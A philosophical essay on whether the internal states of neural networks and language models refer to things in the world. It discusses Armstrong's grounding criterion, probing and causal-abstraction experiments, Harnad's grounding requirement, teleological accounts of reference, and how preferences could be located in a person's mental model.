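Suppose someone trains a neural network on 50 pictures of black cats and 50 of white dogs, until it outputs 1 for every cat and 0 for every dog. They might have trained a colour classifier while thinking it was an animal classifier. In this environment, the output carries 1 bit of information about whether the animal is a cat and 1 bit about whether it is black, so it is a symbol for both by Armstrong's criterion. He says it is meaningless to ask which one the output stands for here, because "cat" and "black" are synonyms among these pictures.

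We need pictures of white cats or black dogs to tell whether a network responds to colour or species. Suppose we show it 100 new pictures, with 25 of each combination of animal and colour. A network that responds to colour would carry 1 bit of information about blackness and none about species, and one that responds to species would do the reverse. A network that outputs 1 only for black cats would carry roughly 0.31 bits about each.

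Armstrong calls the concepts that normally vary together with a given concept its web of connotations. "Black" is in the web of "cat" among the training pictures but not in the wider world, where the web includes "has paws" and "gives birth to live young". Webs can also change over time. If, in a hundred years, most cats came from artificial wombs, "gives birth to live young" would no longer be in the web of "cat".

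Armstrong's answer avoids Fodor's worry about what a pupil's symbol means when lessons end, but it goes too far for a trained network. Once training stops, the network's weights determine what it would output for a white cat, even if it has never seen one. So there is a fact about whether the network responds to colour or species, and an experimenter could find it by recolouring one of the cats. Armstrong's answer works better for a system that is still learning. If a child has only ever seen black cats and then calls a white one a cat, it may be impossible to say whether the child meant this all along or has just extended the word.

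### Two ways to cheat

The criterion takes X and x as given. In *Finding the variables* (2019), Armstrong considers what happens if someone can choose either of them.

Suppose a guard looks into a greenhouse to check for intruders, and X is the guard's belief about whether there is one. The guard can be wrong about intruders. But a critic could define x as "an intruder in plain view, or a convincing mannequin, or a gas that causes hallucinations of people, but not an intruder disguised as a table", and then the guard is never wrong about x. This is the disjunction problem again, and the critic can add as many exceptions as they like.

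The definition of x doesn't need to mention intruders. Suppose someone lists every state a nearby waterfall is in when the guard believes there is an intruder, and every state it is in when the guard doesn't. If they define x as "the waterfall is in one of the states on the first list", X predicts x perfectly. Armstrong adapted this example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's discussion of an older argument. It holds that a waterfall goes through so many states that, with suitable labels, they match the steps of any program, such as one that plays chess. A computation would then have no meaning apart from what an observer reads into it. One reply is that whoever writes the labels must work out the chess moves themselves, so the waterfall isn't computing them.

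Armstrong's remedy for the greenhouse applies the same idea by requiring the definition of x to be simple and to make sense to someone who knows nothing about X. The list of waterfall states fails both requirements, since it is extremely long and nobody could write it without watching the guard. Checking new observations would also help, because a list of past states doesn't classify a state the waterfall has never been in.

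*Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (2020) makes a related point about translation. If an encyclopaedia were written in Linear A, an undeciphered script from ancient Crete, someone with a short text in both Linear A and English could use it to translate the whole encyclopaedia. A random text might also be translatable into truths about the world, but the translation key would be huge, because it would have to contain essentially all of those truths.

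This remedy works well against waterfalls but less well against definitions that are only slightly wrong. "Horse or cow in the dark" is just a few words longer than "horse", makes sense to someone who has never heard of the farmer, and fits the farmer's symbol slightly better. Armstrong doesn't say how much extra complexity is worth accepting for a slightly better fit. He also allows that slightly odd definitions are sometimes useful. For example, comparing "there is a swan" with "there is a white swan" can reveal whether somebody thinks of black swans as swans.

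Simplicity also matters for the thermostat. Armstrong said that it measures current because its reading tracks current better than it tracks temperature. But the robot's estimate depends on the world only through its senses, and, as Baker and colleagues note, processing information can at best preserve it. So the estimate must track the robot's sensory input at least as well as it tracks temperature. If a symbol always stood for whatever it tracked best, the robot's symbol would stand for a pattern of sensory input. However, "the current in this wire" is a simple description, whereas the matching pattern in everything the robot has seen, felt and measured would be enormously complicated. Temperature is the better reading of the robot's symbol because it is much simpler and almost as accurate.

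The second way to cheat is through the choice of X. A superintelligence with access to all of a person's sensory data could estimate the temperature far more accurately than the person can by feel. That estimate is a function of the person's internal state, so by the criterion it could count as one of the person's symbols for temperature, and a very good one, even though the person is unaware of it.

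Armstrong therefore wants to choose X by how the agent uses a concept, without considering how well X correlates with x. He suggests looking at a program's named variables, or at what happens in a person's brain when someone asks "are you feeling hot?" and the answer is yes. A more accurate variable is acceptable if it is natural for the person. For example, people who train themselves to guess temperatures develop an estimate they can consciously access, which one could check by having them write it down. A harder case is a person who may have a good gut instinct about who is trustworthy but hardly ever uses it. Armstrong isn't sure whether that instinct is their symbol for trustworthiness or just an input to their conscious judgement.

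A variable's name is weak evidence of what it stands for, because a programmer can call a variable "temperature" and store rainfall in it. The activations inside a neural network usually have no names.

Armstrong concludes that the criterion is for investigation, not optimisation. People can use it to test whether a person's feeling of heat is a good estimate of temperature (not really), whether a trained person's guess is (somewhat), and whether the sense that someone else is in the room is a good sign of an intruder (very much so). In each case, somebody has already defined both variables without using the criterion. Adjusting x to fit X better will instead produce something like the waterfall, and adjusting X to fit x better will produce the superintelligence's estimate.

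### What changes when someone alters the variable

Researchers who study neural networks do a limited version of what Armstrong warned against when they train probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a feature, such as whether a word is a noun, from the network's internal activations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains that training a probe can be seen as estimating the mutual information between the activations and the feature. The training optimises X because it searches for the combination of activations that best predicts the feature.

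Probes are usually kept linear, meaning they can only take weighted sums of activations, which limits how much processing they can do themselves. The human retina shows why this matters. Its signals contain information about which object a person is looking at, but Baker and colleagues point out that extracting this information requires a lot of further processing. A powerful enough classifier could do that processing itself and make it look as if the retina recognises objects.

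A successful linear probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Baker and colleagues describe experiments in which a monkey watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many parts of the monkey's nervous system carry information about this motion. There is stronger evidence that one visual area, MT, represents its direction, because experimenters changed the monkey's decisions by intervening on that area.

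Correlation also doesn't show whether the variable in the world affects the internal one. The month counter in a phone predicts the temperature outdoors fairly well, but the temperature has no effect on the counter. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show which variable affects the other either. Armstrong's set of environments, E, partly solves this problem. If E includes a heatwave in January or a flight from London to Sydney, the counter will predict the temperature much less accurately. Moving the thermometer into the sun or swapping the wire works in the same way. These are interventions on the chain between x and X, although Armstrong describes them as new environments.

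So a causal account needs two kinds of experiment. The first changes the world to see whether the variable changes with it, and the second changes the variable to see whether behaviour changes. Armstrong's criterion covers much of the first kind but none of the second.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of activations represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the feature. In her toy example, the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher could use a probe to check whether the activations carry information about parts of speech. If BERT uses that information, removing it should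 make BERT worse at judging grammar. Finally, the researcher could change the activations for this sentence so that they mark "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then accepts the sentence, a misrepresentation probably explains the error.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation requirement, partly because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects that tying representation to one task makes claims about it less general. The second objection is reasonable, but a test of what a symbol refers to needs some standard for error. Without one, BERT's activations could stand for "verb, or 'waltzes' in this sentence", and BERT would have made no mistake about the word.

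Causal abstraction extends the method from single variables to whole algorithms. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm and a map that matches its variables to parts of the network. The network implements the algorithm if intervening on a variable and intervening on the parts matched to it have corresponding effects. *Causal Abstraction* demonstrates this with a small network whose weights were set by hand to carry out a known algorithm. The 2023 paper then examines a trained network, whose weights don't reveal the algorithm on inspection. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) expresses the condition as a requirement that intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms give the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

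A researcher might think that a network controlling a furnace averages the readings of two thermometers and turns the furnace on if the average is below 20 degrees. To test this, they run the network on readings of 16 and 18, and it turns the furnace on. They run it again on 24 and 26, and it leaves the furnace off. They then repeat the first run, but replace the activations that supposedly hold the average with those from the second run. If these activations do hold the average, the network will now leave the furnace off, even though the thermometers still read 16 and 18. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. Large networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, researchers can measure how closely they match by the proportion of such swaps that have equivalent effects in the network and the algorithm.

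The swaps are much better evidence than a probe's accuracy that the network uses an average, but they don't show that the average stands for a temperature. They would work just as well if somebody connected the network to a simulated house or to two rain gauges. To show that the average tracks the room's temperature, someone still has to heat the room and check whether the average changes.

Interventions also don't remove the problem of choosing variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They also tested this on untrained language models with random weights. The task was to work out who receives something in a sentence, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer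 is "Mary". With complicated enough maps, 100% of the swaps had the effect the algorithm predicted, even though the models couldn't do the task.

This is the waterfall argument again, since the map performs the computation that the network was supposed to perform. Requiring a linear map prevents this, but Sutter and colleagues point to growing evidence that networks encode some features non-linearly, and a linear map would miss those. They call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to trade the map's complexity against its accuracy. Still, their results suggest that complexity is worth measuring, because simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on. One would expect this if the models were gradually learning to perform more of the computation themselves.

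Showing that a system uses an internal state also does not settle exactly what that state stands for. Baker and colleagues give the frog as an example. Biologists have known for decades which part of its brain controls its strike at prey, but what that part represents is still disputed.

### Where the variables come from

Two commenters on Armstrong's *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* objected to its starting point. One said he had assumed an ontology without justification. The other said that using variables as the basic unit shows that the gap between syntax and semantics has already been bridged. On this view, a person understands what a cup is by using one, long before they have a word for it, and the word is an arbitrary label for a meaning they already have.

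This is a strong objection if the criterion is meant to answer Harnad's question of how a symbol could have meaning without an interpreter, because somebody has to choose X, x and E before the test can begin. But choosing what to measure doesn't make the result depend on the chooser. The thermostat's reading would follow the current even if nobody had thought of comparing them. We can therefore use Armstrong's criterion to show that a proposed interpretation is wrong, but not to generate interpretations or to decide between two that have passed every test so far.

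The tester also has no direct access to x, only to their own measurements and concepts. Armstrong accepted this in his 2020 essay and dropped the requirement that the world itself contain well-defined features. Instead, one agent, B, compares its own features with its best guess about the features of another agent, A. A's feature is perfectly grounded, from B's point of view, if B has a feature of its own such that, whatever B has experienced,

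P(A's feature = n) = P(B's feature = n)

for every value n, with both probabilities assigned by B. Suppose the features are A's and B's estimates of how many people are in a room. Perfect grounding would require B to defer to A's count even when B is in the room and A isn't, so Armstrong considers it too strong in general. In practice, B has to work out when A is likely to be right. The question becomes what A's symbols are grounded as, and in what contexts.

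This version no longer needs a perfect description of the world, but B's guesses about A can now be completely wrong without B noticing. In Armstrong's example, A feels fear and disgust together only when A is cold. B treats the combination as a single feature, "cold", and correctly uses it to predict the temperature, although A may have no such feature. B could test this by intervening to cause both feelings while A is in a warm room. If A went to fetch a coat, the combination would be working as "cold" for A. If A backed away as if from something rotten, B would have been wrong about what A's feelings were about, even though B had used them to predict the temperature correctly.

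## Whether language models' internal representations refer to the world

A language model can answer many questions about Paris, but that doesn't settle whether anything inside the model refers to Paris. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Many layers of calculation update each vector using the vectors around it, and the model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so the vector for "horse" lies close to the vector for "pony". A model trained only on text learns this similarity from how the words are used, without ever perceiving a horse.

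A word that a language model prints might refer to something even if none of the model's internal states do. When a photocopier prints "Paris", the word on the page refers to Paris, but we wouldn't expect anything inside the photocopier to represent Paris. Some arguments about language models concern their printed words and others their internal states, and an argument that works for one may not work for the other.

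### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) made the best-known argument against meaning in language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They claimed that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They defined form as the observable part of language, such as marks or sounds, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

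Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is extremely good at spotting statistical patterns. It then cuts the cable and starts answering both castaways itself. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when asked about objects it had never perceived, for instance when asked how to build a coconut catapult. *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. It therefore uses a stronger version of the story, in which the castaways never notice the switch, yet the octopus's messages still seem to mean nothing in themselves.

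The stronger version of the octopus argument has much the same weakness as the Chinese Room. The original version made a prediction about behaviour, which language models have exceeded. The stronger version makes no prediction and relies on the intuition that an octopus that has never seen a coconut can't be talking about coconuts. That intuition is reasonable when applied to understanding, but a causal theory of reference needs some reason to exclude the octopus's use of "coconut", since coconuts caused the castaways' messages, which in turn caused the octopus to use the word as it does.

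Patterns in text also carry more information about meaning than the octopus story suggests. In an example Armstrong gave in 2020, we suspect that the unknown word "snark" means fur and that another, "gavagai", means either a rabbit or a cooked meal. "Gavagai" then probably means rabbit if "snark" nearly always appears with it, and a meal if "snark" almost never does. One commenter added that with enough text in Linear A, we could translate it without a bilingual inscription, because the text describes a world that its readers share. However, both examples rely on a reader who already knows about fur, rabbits and the rest of the world, knowledge that the octopus lacks.

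### Words learned from words

Harnad still holds that a system must ground some of its words through the senses. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him and suggests that they come partly from regularities that appear in language at a very large scale. But he thinks ChatGPT lacks "direct sensorimotor grounding", which would connect its words to the things they refer to through sensing and acting on those things.

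In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, a later conversation with another language model, Harnad distinguishes direct from indirect grounding. A child grounds "cat" directly by learning to recognise cats and to treat them differently from other things. People ground a word indirectly when they learn it from a description, such as "a zebra is a striped horse". This only works if they have already grounded the words in the description.

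Harnad calls the smallest set of words a person must ground directly, in order to learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions, a MinSet. Its size depends on how the definitions connect. Suppose a dictionary defines "hot" as "not cold", "cold" as "not hot" and "warm" as "somewhat hot". Leaving aside "not" and "somewhat", which don't name categories of things, a person who has learned "hot" by touching a stove can work out the other two words. This dictionary's MinSet is therefore one word, though a real dictionary's is larger. Harnad calls models trained only on text "just ungrounded tools (like dictionaries) for the grounded user". They have learned no word directly, so on his view they can't ground any others, however many definitions their training data contains.

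Harnad requires a robot whose use of words and interactions with things can't be told apart from a person's, however long it is tested. A language model with a camera attached wouldn't satisfy him, and he compares systems that only go partway to a toddler with a dictionary. Harnad's standard might be a good one for human understanding, but it is too high for reference. A dog would fail it, yet the dog's brain very probably has states that stand for food and for its owner.

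In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière raise a different objection. Linking the word "cat" to a visual representation of cats only links one internal state to another, and something still has to make the visual representation about cats. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would link "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movements of kicking, but it would only be predicting recordings, much as a language model predicts text.

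This is a good argument against the idea that sensory data alone produces reference. It is less convincing against Harnad, because he requires a system to act on the things its words refer to, and the network in the story has never acted on a ball.

### Peano, Luke and the ants

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reject the requirement of direct contact. Suppose ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved this, but the ants haven't said anything.

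Luke knows of Peano only from one sentence, which wrongly credited him with something Gödel did. He has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel. If Luke's beliefs determined what he referred to by "Peano", he would be referring to Gödel. But he still refers to Peano, because he picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Kripke and Putnam developed this account of names.

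A language model might train on the sentence Luke read and then produce it. The model has no experience of Peano either, but Luke's case shows that reference doesn't require any. Its training text differs from the ants' trail because people wrote it and used the name to refer to someone. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the important question is whether the model belongs to a community of speakers whose use of "Peano" traces back to him. They think models look more like Luke than the ants, but they don't claim to have settled the matter.

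They consider two reasons for excluding models from the community. The first is that speakers must be able to draw ordinary inferences, such as that an elm is a tree. This is a poor reason to exclude language models, because they are good at connecting words with other words. The second is that speakers must intend to refer to something. If this means intending to refer to whatever fits one's beliefs, Luke's case refutes it, since he would then refer to Gödel. A weaker requirement, that speakers intend to use a word as others do, is more plausible but harder to assess in a model, because we would first have to know whether the model has intentions at all.

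The argument shows that a model's lack of direct contact with Peano doesn't prevent its words from referring to him. But the argument is only about words, and Mandelkern and Linzen explicitly leave open whether the model itself refers to anything. The photocopier's "Peano" has the same history as Luke's, so that history can't tell us whether a model has an internal state that stands for Peano. To find that out, we need to know what the model's states do.

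### What training selects

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to answer that question. In a 2026 post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they say that an internal state refers to something in the world if it meets two conditions:

1. The state carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long and indirect causal chain.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried that information.

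The second condition allows for error, as in the teleological theories of the frog.

They argue that language models meet the first condition through the people who wrote their training text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts about it still refer to it because they learned about it from others, and a language model likewise learns about it from what people have written.

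The second condition is harder to meet. The model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and success at that depends only on text. But most chatbots go through further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces several answers to each prompt, and people rank them by standards such as truthfulness and helpfulness. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and its predictions serve as rewards for training the first. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives the first model the function of producing true statements. Its success then depends on how the world is, and training preserves some internal states because the information they carry about the world helps the model give true answers.

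They argue more tentatively that a prompt can temporarily give a model such a function. If the prompt lists several colour names with their numerical codes and then asks for the code of another colour, the right answer depends on the colour.

The weak point is the human raters, who reward answers they judge to be true and may judge wrongly. If a bridge opened in 1931 but the raters believe it opened in 1932, training will favour the state that leads the model to say 1932. For most facts the raters are right, so the training history fits equally well with the state having the function of tracking the facts or of tracking what raters believe. Dretske's magnetic bacteria raise the same problem. It leaves unclear whether the model's states refer to bridges or to opinions about bridges, though it doesn't show that they refer to nothing.

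A commenter on the 2026 post objected that the theory would also give meaning to the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller, since engineers select those states for guiding successful behaviour too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could probably accept this, because they claim only that some states of language models refer. They explicitly don't claim that the models understand anything or have minds.

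Other philosophers disagree with them. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that they have identified the right kind of grounding but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. *Understanding AI* (2024) goes further than they do and argues that language models already understand language in an elementary sense.

### Borrowed grounding

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem instead of solving it, because they rely on connections people have already made between words and the world.

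The paper expresses part of this mathematically. Let h be a person's situation, including what they know and want to find out. P_human(h) is the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable human writing on the question. P_AI(h) is the set of claims that a reader takes from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

The model's answer is sound if the human sources support every claim in it. Suppose a museum states on its website that it opens at ten and is closed on Mondays. "It opens at ten" is sound but incomplete. "It opens at ten and entry is free" is unsound if the price isn't on the website, even if entry really is free.

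This is a useful definition of what people call hallucination, but it doesn't help much in understanding reference. Floridi and colleagues discuss a company's support chatbot that correctly answered a programming question, which they count as a failure because the answer wasn't in the company's materials. They also accept that a sound answer can be false if the human sources are wrong. So the formula measures agreement with a body of text, and it would work just as well for a search engine.

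Their argument about reference depends on experience of the world, a relation their diagram includes for people but not for models. A person can learn that Paris is the capital of France by visiting it, studying maps or reading what others wrote. They argue that a model learns only that people write "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts. If its internal states do track Paris, that is because human authors established the connection. They add that people can give reasons for what they say and answer for their mistakes, while a model whose weights are adjusted after a penalty does neither.

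A text-only model depends entirely on people for its connection to Paris, but Floridi and colleagues count reading among the ways a person's concept of Paris gets connected to the city. If reading can do this for somebody who has never been to France, they need to explain why it can't for a model. The natural explanation is Harnad's, that the reader has grounded other words directly and can build on them. So their disagreement with Coelho Mollo and Millière is largely about whether a system can borrow all of its reference or must first have some of its own. The examples of Luke and uranium can't settle this, because they involve people who have also seen trees, touched metal and met other people.

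In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) accepts that a model's reference would be borrowed and asks what form it could take inside a network. He objects to picturing reference as a hook between one word and one thing. A geography student may think of Paris as a capital, while an art historian thinks of its museums. They can still talk about the same city because they can correct each other, answer questions about it, and tell it apart from Paris, Texas. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a referential profile.

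Language models don't have the memories and perceptions that help form human profiles. But Rhee argues that people's use of "Paris" leaves traces in text, and that training turns these traces into stable numerical relations. A model has to use different parts of the profile to continue "The Louvre is located in" than to continue "Paris is the capital of", and a different profile for a sentence about Paris, Texas. Rhee sees indirect evidence for profiles in research that found features inside models for particular entities, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and neurons involved in recalling particular facts.

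This is more useful than a chain of use for studying internal states, because it predicts something researchers can look for. A model's state after reading "Paris" should differ depending on which of the two cities the text means, and the difference should affect what the model writes next. But a profile made only of relations among words doesn't determine which city it describes. Rhee still needs the word's history to determine that, and he presents his account as an extension of the historical one.

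### What experiments have found

*The Vector Grounding Problem* describes several experiments that tested whether models trained on text contain information about the world. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues trained probes on models' internal representations to predict the GPS coordinates of cities and countries, and whether two countries share a border. Every model they tried did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The same year, Abdou and colleagues found that models' vectors for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours in CIELAB, a colour space where distance corresponds to how different two colours look.

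Both results are correlations. They support the claim that the models' states carry information about places and colours, which is Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition. They don't show that the models use this information.

Patel and Pavlick (2022) drew small grid worlds using text characters and gave language models a few examples of which words, such as "left" or "north-east", went with which positions. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, could extend the pattern to grids and direction words that weren't in the examples, but smaller models couldn't. GPT-3 could do this even in rotated worlds, where it couldn't have relied just on the usual associations of "north". After seeing examples of colour names paired with their RGB codes, it also did well at giving the codes for other colours. However, the experimenters changed only the prompt and nothing inside the model.

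These studies show that the structure of a model's vectors resembles the structure of something in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that this isn't enough for reference, because similar structures are easy to find. If six colours were spaced evenly around a circle, and six word vectors in a model formed the same circle, there would be twelve ways to pair the words with the colours that keep all the distances the same (six rotations, and six more with the order reversed). Only one would pair every word with the right colour, and each of the other eleven would get at least four words wrong. Real colours are less symmetrical, which rules out many wrong pairings, but something other than structure still has to connect the vectors to colours rather than to other things with the same arrangement.

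In 2023, Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 models trained only on images. They could map one kind of model's vectors onto the other's with simple linear transformations, and the match improved as the models grew. A likely explanation for this shared structure is that the same world shaped both the text and the images. The result supports the view that text reflects the structure of the world, although the evidence is again correlational.

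Experiments with the board game Othello went further by altering the models' internal states. Othello-GPT is a language model trained only on lists of moves, with no information about the board or the rules. Researchers found that it develops an internal representation of which pieces are where. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, work on such models also shows that these representations causally affect the models' outputs. This fits their second condition, because tracking the board helps a model predict the next move, so training would favour states that track it.

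However, Othello-GPT is an unusual case, because the list of moves completely determines the position on the board, so the model can work out the position from the text alone. With most things people write about, the text doesn't determine all the facts. Othello-GPT's representation also stands for the abstract position in the game, not the plastic pieces. If somebody knocked the pieces off a real board halfway through a game, the list of moves would stay the same, and so would the model's representation.

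Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how words become connected to what is going on around them. Floridi and colleagues summarise the design. The researchers used one kind of token for things in the environment and another for words in the conversation, so that, for example, a horse in the scene and the spoken word "horse" would have nothing in common to begin with. They then measured the model's surprisal at a word, which is

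−log₂ P(word | context)

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is in its context. If the context raises the probability of "horse" from 1/8 to 1/2, the word's surprisal falls from 3 bits to 1. In both text-only models and models that also took images, a matching cue in the environment lowered a word's surprisal by more than the co-occurrence of the cue's token and the word's token in the training data could explain.

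The researchers traced this to a group of attention heads in the middle layers. An attention head is a part of the network that moves information from one position in the text to another. These heads gathered information about the environment and passed it to the position where the model was predicting the next word. When the researchers disabled some of them, surprisal rose and the model performed worse.

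The researchers varied both the cue and the mechanism that uses it, so the study includes both kinds of experiment that a causal account needs. The results are good evidence that a model can learn a working connection between a word and a separate sign of the thing the word names. Floridi and colleagues reply that the sign is itself a representation, either a token that a person wrote or an array of pixels. They are right about the text-only models. Nothing outside the text affected those models, so the experiment is stronger evidence of how a connection to the world could work than of whether one exists.

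| Experiment | What the experimenters varied | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Places and colours (Liétard; Abdou) | Nothing, as they compared existing representations | Whether states carry information about the world |
| Grids and colour codes (Patel and Pavlick) | The examples in the prompt | Whether a prompt can set a task that depends on more than text |
| Text and image models (Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard) | Nothing, as they compared trained models | Whether text has an imprint of the world |
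| Othello | The internal board state | Whether the model uses the state, as the selection condition requires |
| Cues and words (Wu and colleagues) | The cue, and the attention heads that pass it on | Whether a cue has a causal effect on the choice of word |

### Images, tools and rewards

A text-only model is connected to horses only through people's descriptions of them. Image input gives a model a shorter causal chain to horses, because the horse itself affects the image, and if the horse in front of the camera walks away, the input changes.

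Coelho Mollo and Millière think this is still not enough. They conclude that CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, has no function that involves the world, because its training rewards it only for finding which image and caption came together. On their view, a chatbot trained only on text and human feedback might refer to horses while CLIP does not. This contrast seems hard to defend. A rater's approval of an answer usually depends on whether the answer is true, but whether "a horse in a field" is the right caption also usually depends on whether there is a horse in the picture. If the raters' feedback is enough to give the chatbot a function that involves the world, matching captions to images should be enough to give CLIP one too.

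Floridi and colleagues argue the opposite, that no amount of image data would help. An image file is a representation that people made using a device, and even a robot processes sensor data rather than the world itself. But human brains would also fail this standard, because they receive nerve signals from the retina rather than the objects themselves. Floridi and colleagues answer that people have a rich, embodied experience of the world. That may be true, but Harnad's original standard for grounding explicitly excluded subjective experience, and Floridi and colleagues don't explain what it adds to reference.

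Giving a language model a robot body does not necessarily change how its words connect to the world. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and a separate controller moves the robot. Nobody retrained the language model on the results, so whether the robot finds the apple has no effect on it. In a 2020 experiment, by contrast, Hill and colleagues trained an agent in a virtual room. The agent looked at an unfamiliar object and received the text "This is a dax". The experimenters then moved everything around and told it to pick up a dax, and it received a reward only if it chose the right object. Its success depended on the object itself rather than on anyone's opinion of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this agent's word referred to something, at least in its virtual world. Their 2026 post gives newer examples, such as Google's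 Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, and the robot's physical state and movements.

Unlike human feedback, rewards based on results can therefore separate what is true from what raters believe, because a robot that reaches for a cup that isn't there will fail to pick it up, whatever anyone thinks. But these rewards don't completely remove the disjunction problem. If a sensor in the gripper decides whether the robot has picked up the cup, training fits both "holding the cup" and "pressing the sensor". A second sensor or a camera would rule out many such cases, which is another reason to prefer systems that can check the same thing in several independent ways.

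A model that uses a tool to read a thermometer will give a different answer when somebody heats the room, even though its training text is fixed. Floridi and colleagues classify a tool's output as more text for the model to process, but the temperature caused this text a moment earlier, with no author in between. It is harder to say what refers to the temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it is the underlying model, one module, or the whole system of model, memory and tools over time. If someone swaps the thermometer for a rain gauge without telling the model, the system's answers will follow the rain, although the model itself has not changed. This suggests that at least part of the connection to temperature was outside the model.

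### Relativity from papers up to 1904

In 2020, when GPT-3 was new, Armstrong predicted that GPT models would level off at or near the best current human ability, because he thought their symbols were almost certainly ungrounded.

Armstrong compares two models that could both predict human writing: a complete physical model of people and enough of the universe around them, and a simplified model of how people produce text. He found it implausible that GPT-3 was modelling people "from electrons upwards", so he thought it was probably using something like the simplified model. As long as that model kept working, nothing in training would push GPT-3's successors towards the physical one. Examples of such a push would be reinforcement learning, a different training objective, or people ranking the outputs and adjusting the code.

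Armstrong also proposed testing whether GPT-3 or a successor could produce special and general relativity if given every physics paper written up to 1904, perhaps excluding those of Hendrik Lorentz, who had already worked out part of the mathematics of special relativity. He wrote that he would be extremely surprised and mildly terrified if it did, because he thought it could succeed only by understanding physics in a grounded way.

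The argument about two models leaves out a third possibility, a model that represents some parts of the world and not others. A lot of text reports facts that its writers didn't decide. The times in a table of eclipses depend on the sun and moon, and a model of how astronomers write won't predict next year's table. A model that represented the orbits would predict it much better, without representing anything about electrons. So training on text does lead a model towards representing parts of the world, wherever doing so helps it predict the text. Othello-GPT is a small example of this. It is unclear how much of the world a model comes to represent this way, because imitating the style and repeating common claims is already enough to predict most text well.

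The prediction is also hard to check against current systems. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models have become more capable since 2023, more often accept images and use tools, and depend more on further training. That training includes human rankings and reinforcement learning, the pressures that Armstrong had said were missing. If a model trained this way surpasses the best human experts, the prediction is wrong about the GPT series as companies developed it, but the narrower claim that predicting text alone leads to a plateau could still be true.

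The 1904 test would come closer to testing the narrower claim, since it restricts what the model can read. But failing it would prove very little. Thousands of physicists in 1904 had seen clocks and trains and handled magnets, so their words were as well grounded as anyone's, yet almost none of them could have invented general relativity. A commenter on Armstrong's essay similarly argued that a model could understand language as well as people do and still be unable to invent such a theory. Another replied with the example of a student who has memorised the formulas of calculus but can't derive them, which suggests shallow understanding. That is a fair reply about understanding, but it doesn't apply to reference, because the student's symbol for speed stands for speed whether or not the student can derive anything.

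Success would be more informative. A model that produced relativity from those papers would have done more than repeat what physicists wrote, and it would very probably have internal states corresponding to quantities such as mass and time. Whether those states referred to mass and time would still depend on the theory of reference. Under Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, they would refer only if training had selected them for carrying information about those quantities. Harnad would still object that the model had never physically interacted with objects such as clocks.

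## What a preference refers to inside a person's mental model

Before anyone can restate a person's preference in an AI's terms, they have to find it in the person and work out what its parts refer to in that person's mental model. Armstrong's 2019 plan looks for preferences in the person's thoughts, because he and a co-author had already shown that behaviour alone can't reveal them.

### One difference at a time

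In Armstrong's plan, a partial preference is a comparison between two situations in a person's mental model that differ in only one respect. Someone who thinks "I wish I was rich" compares being rich with being poor. Someone who avoids an alley for fear of a mugging compares walking down it with staying out. Someone who thinks a bad moment would be much worse with witnesses around compares the moment with and without them.

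The model behind the alley preference contains the walker, the alley, a possible mugger and little else, so it doesn't cover whether to use the alley to escape a fire. The limits of these models also explain why preferences that look contradictory often aren't. A person can consistently want no witnesses when tripping on the stairs but want them in the alley, because each preference belongs to its own contextual model.

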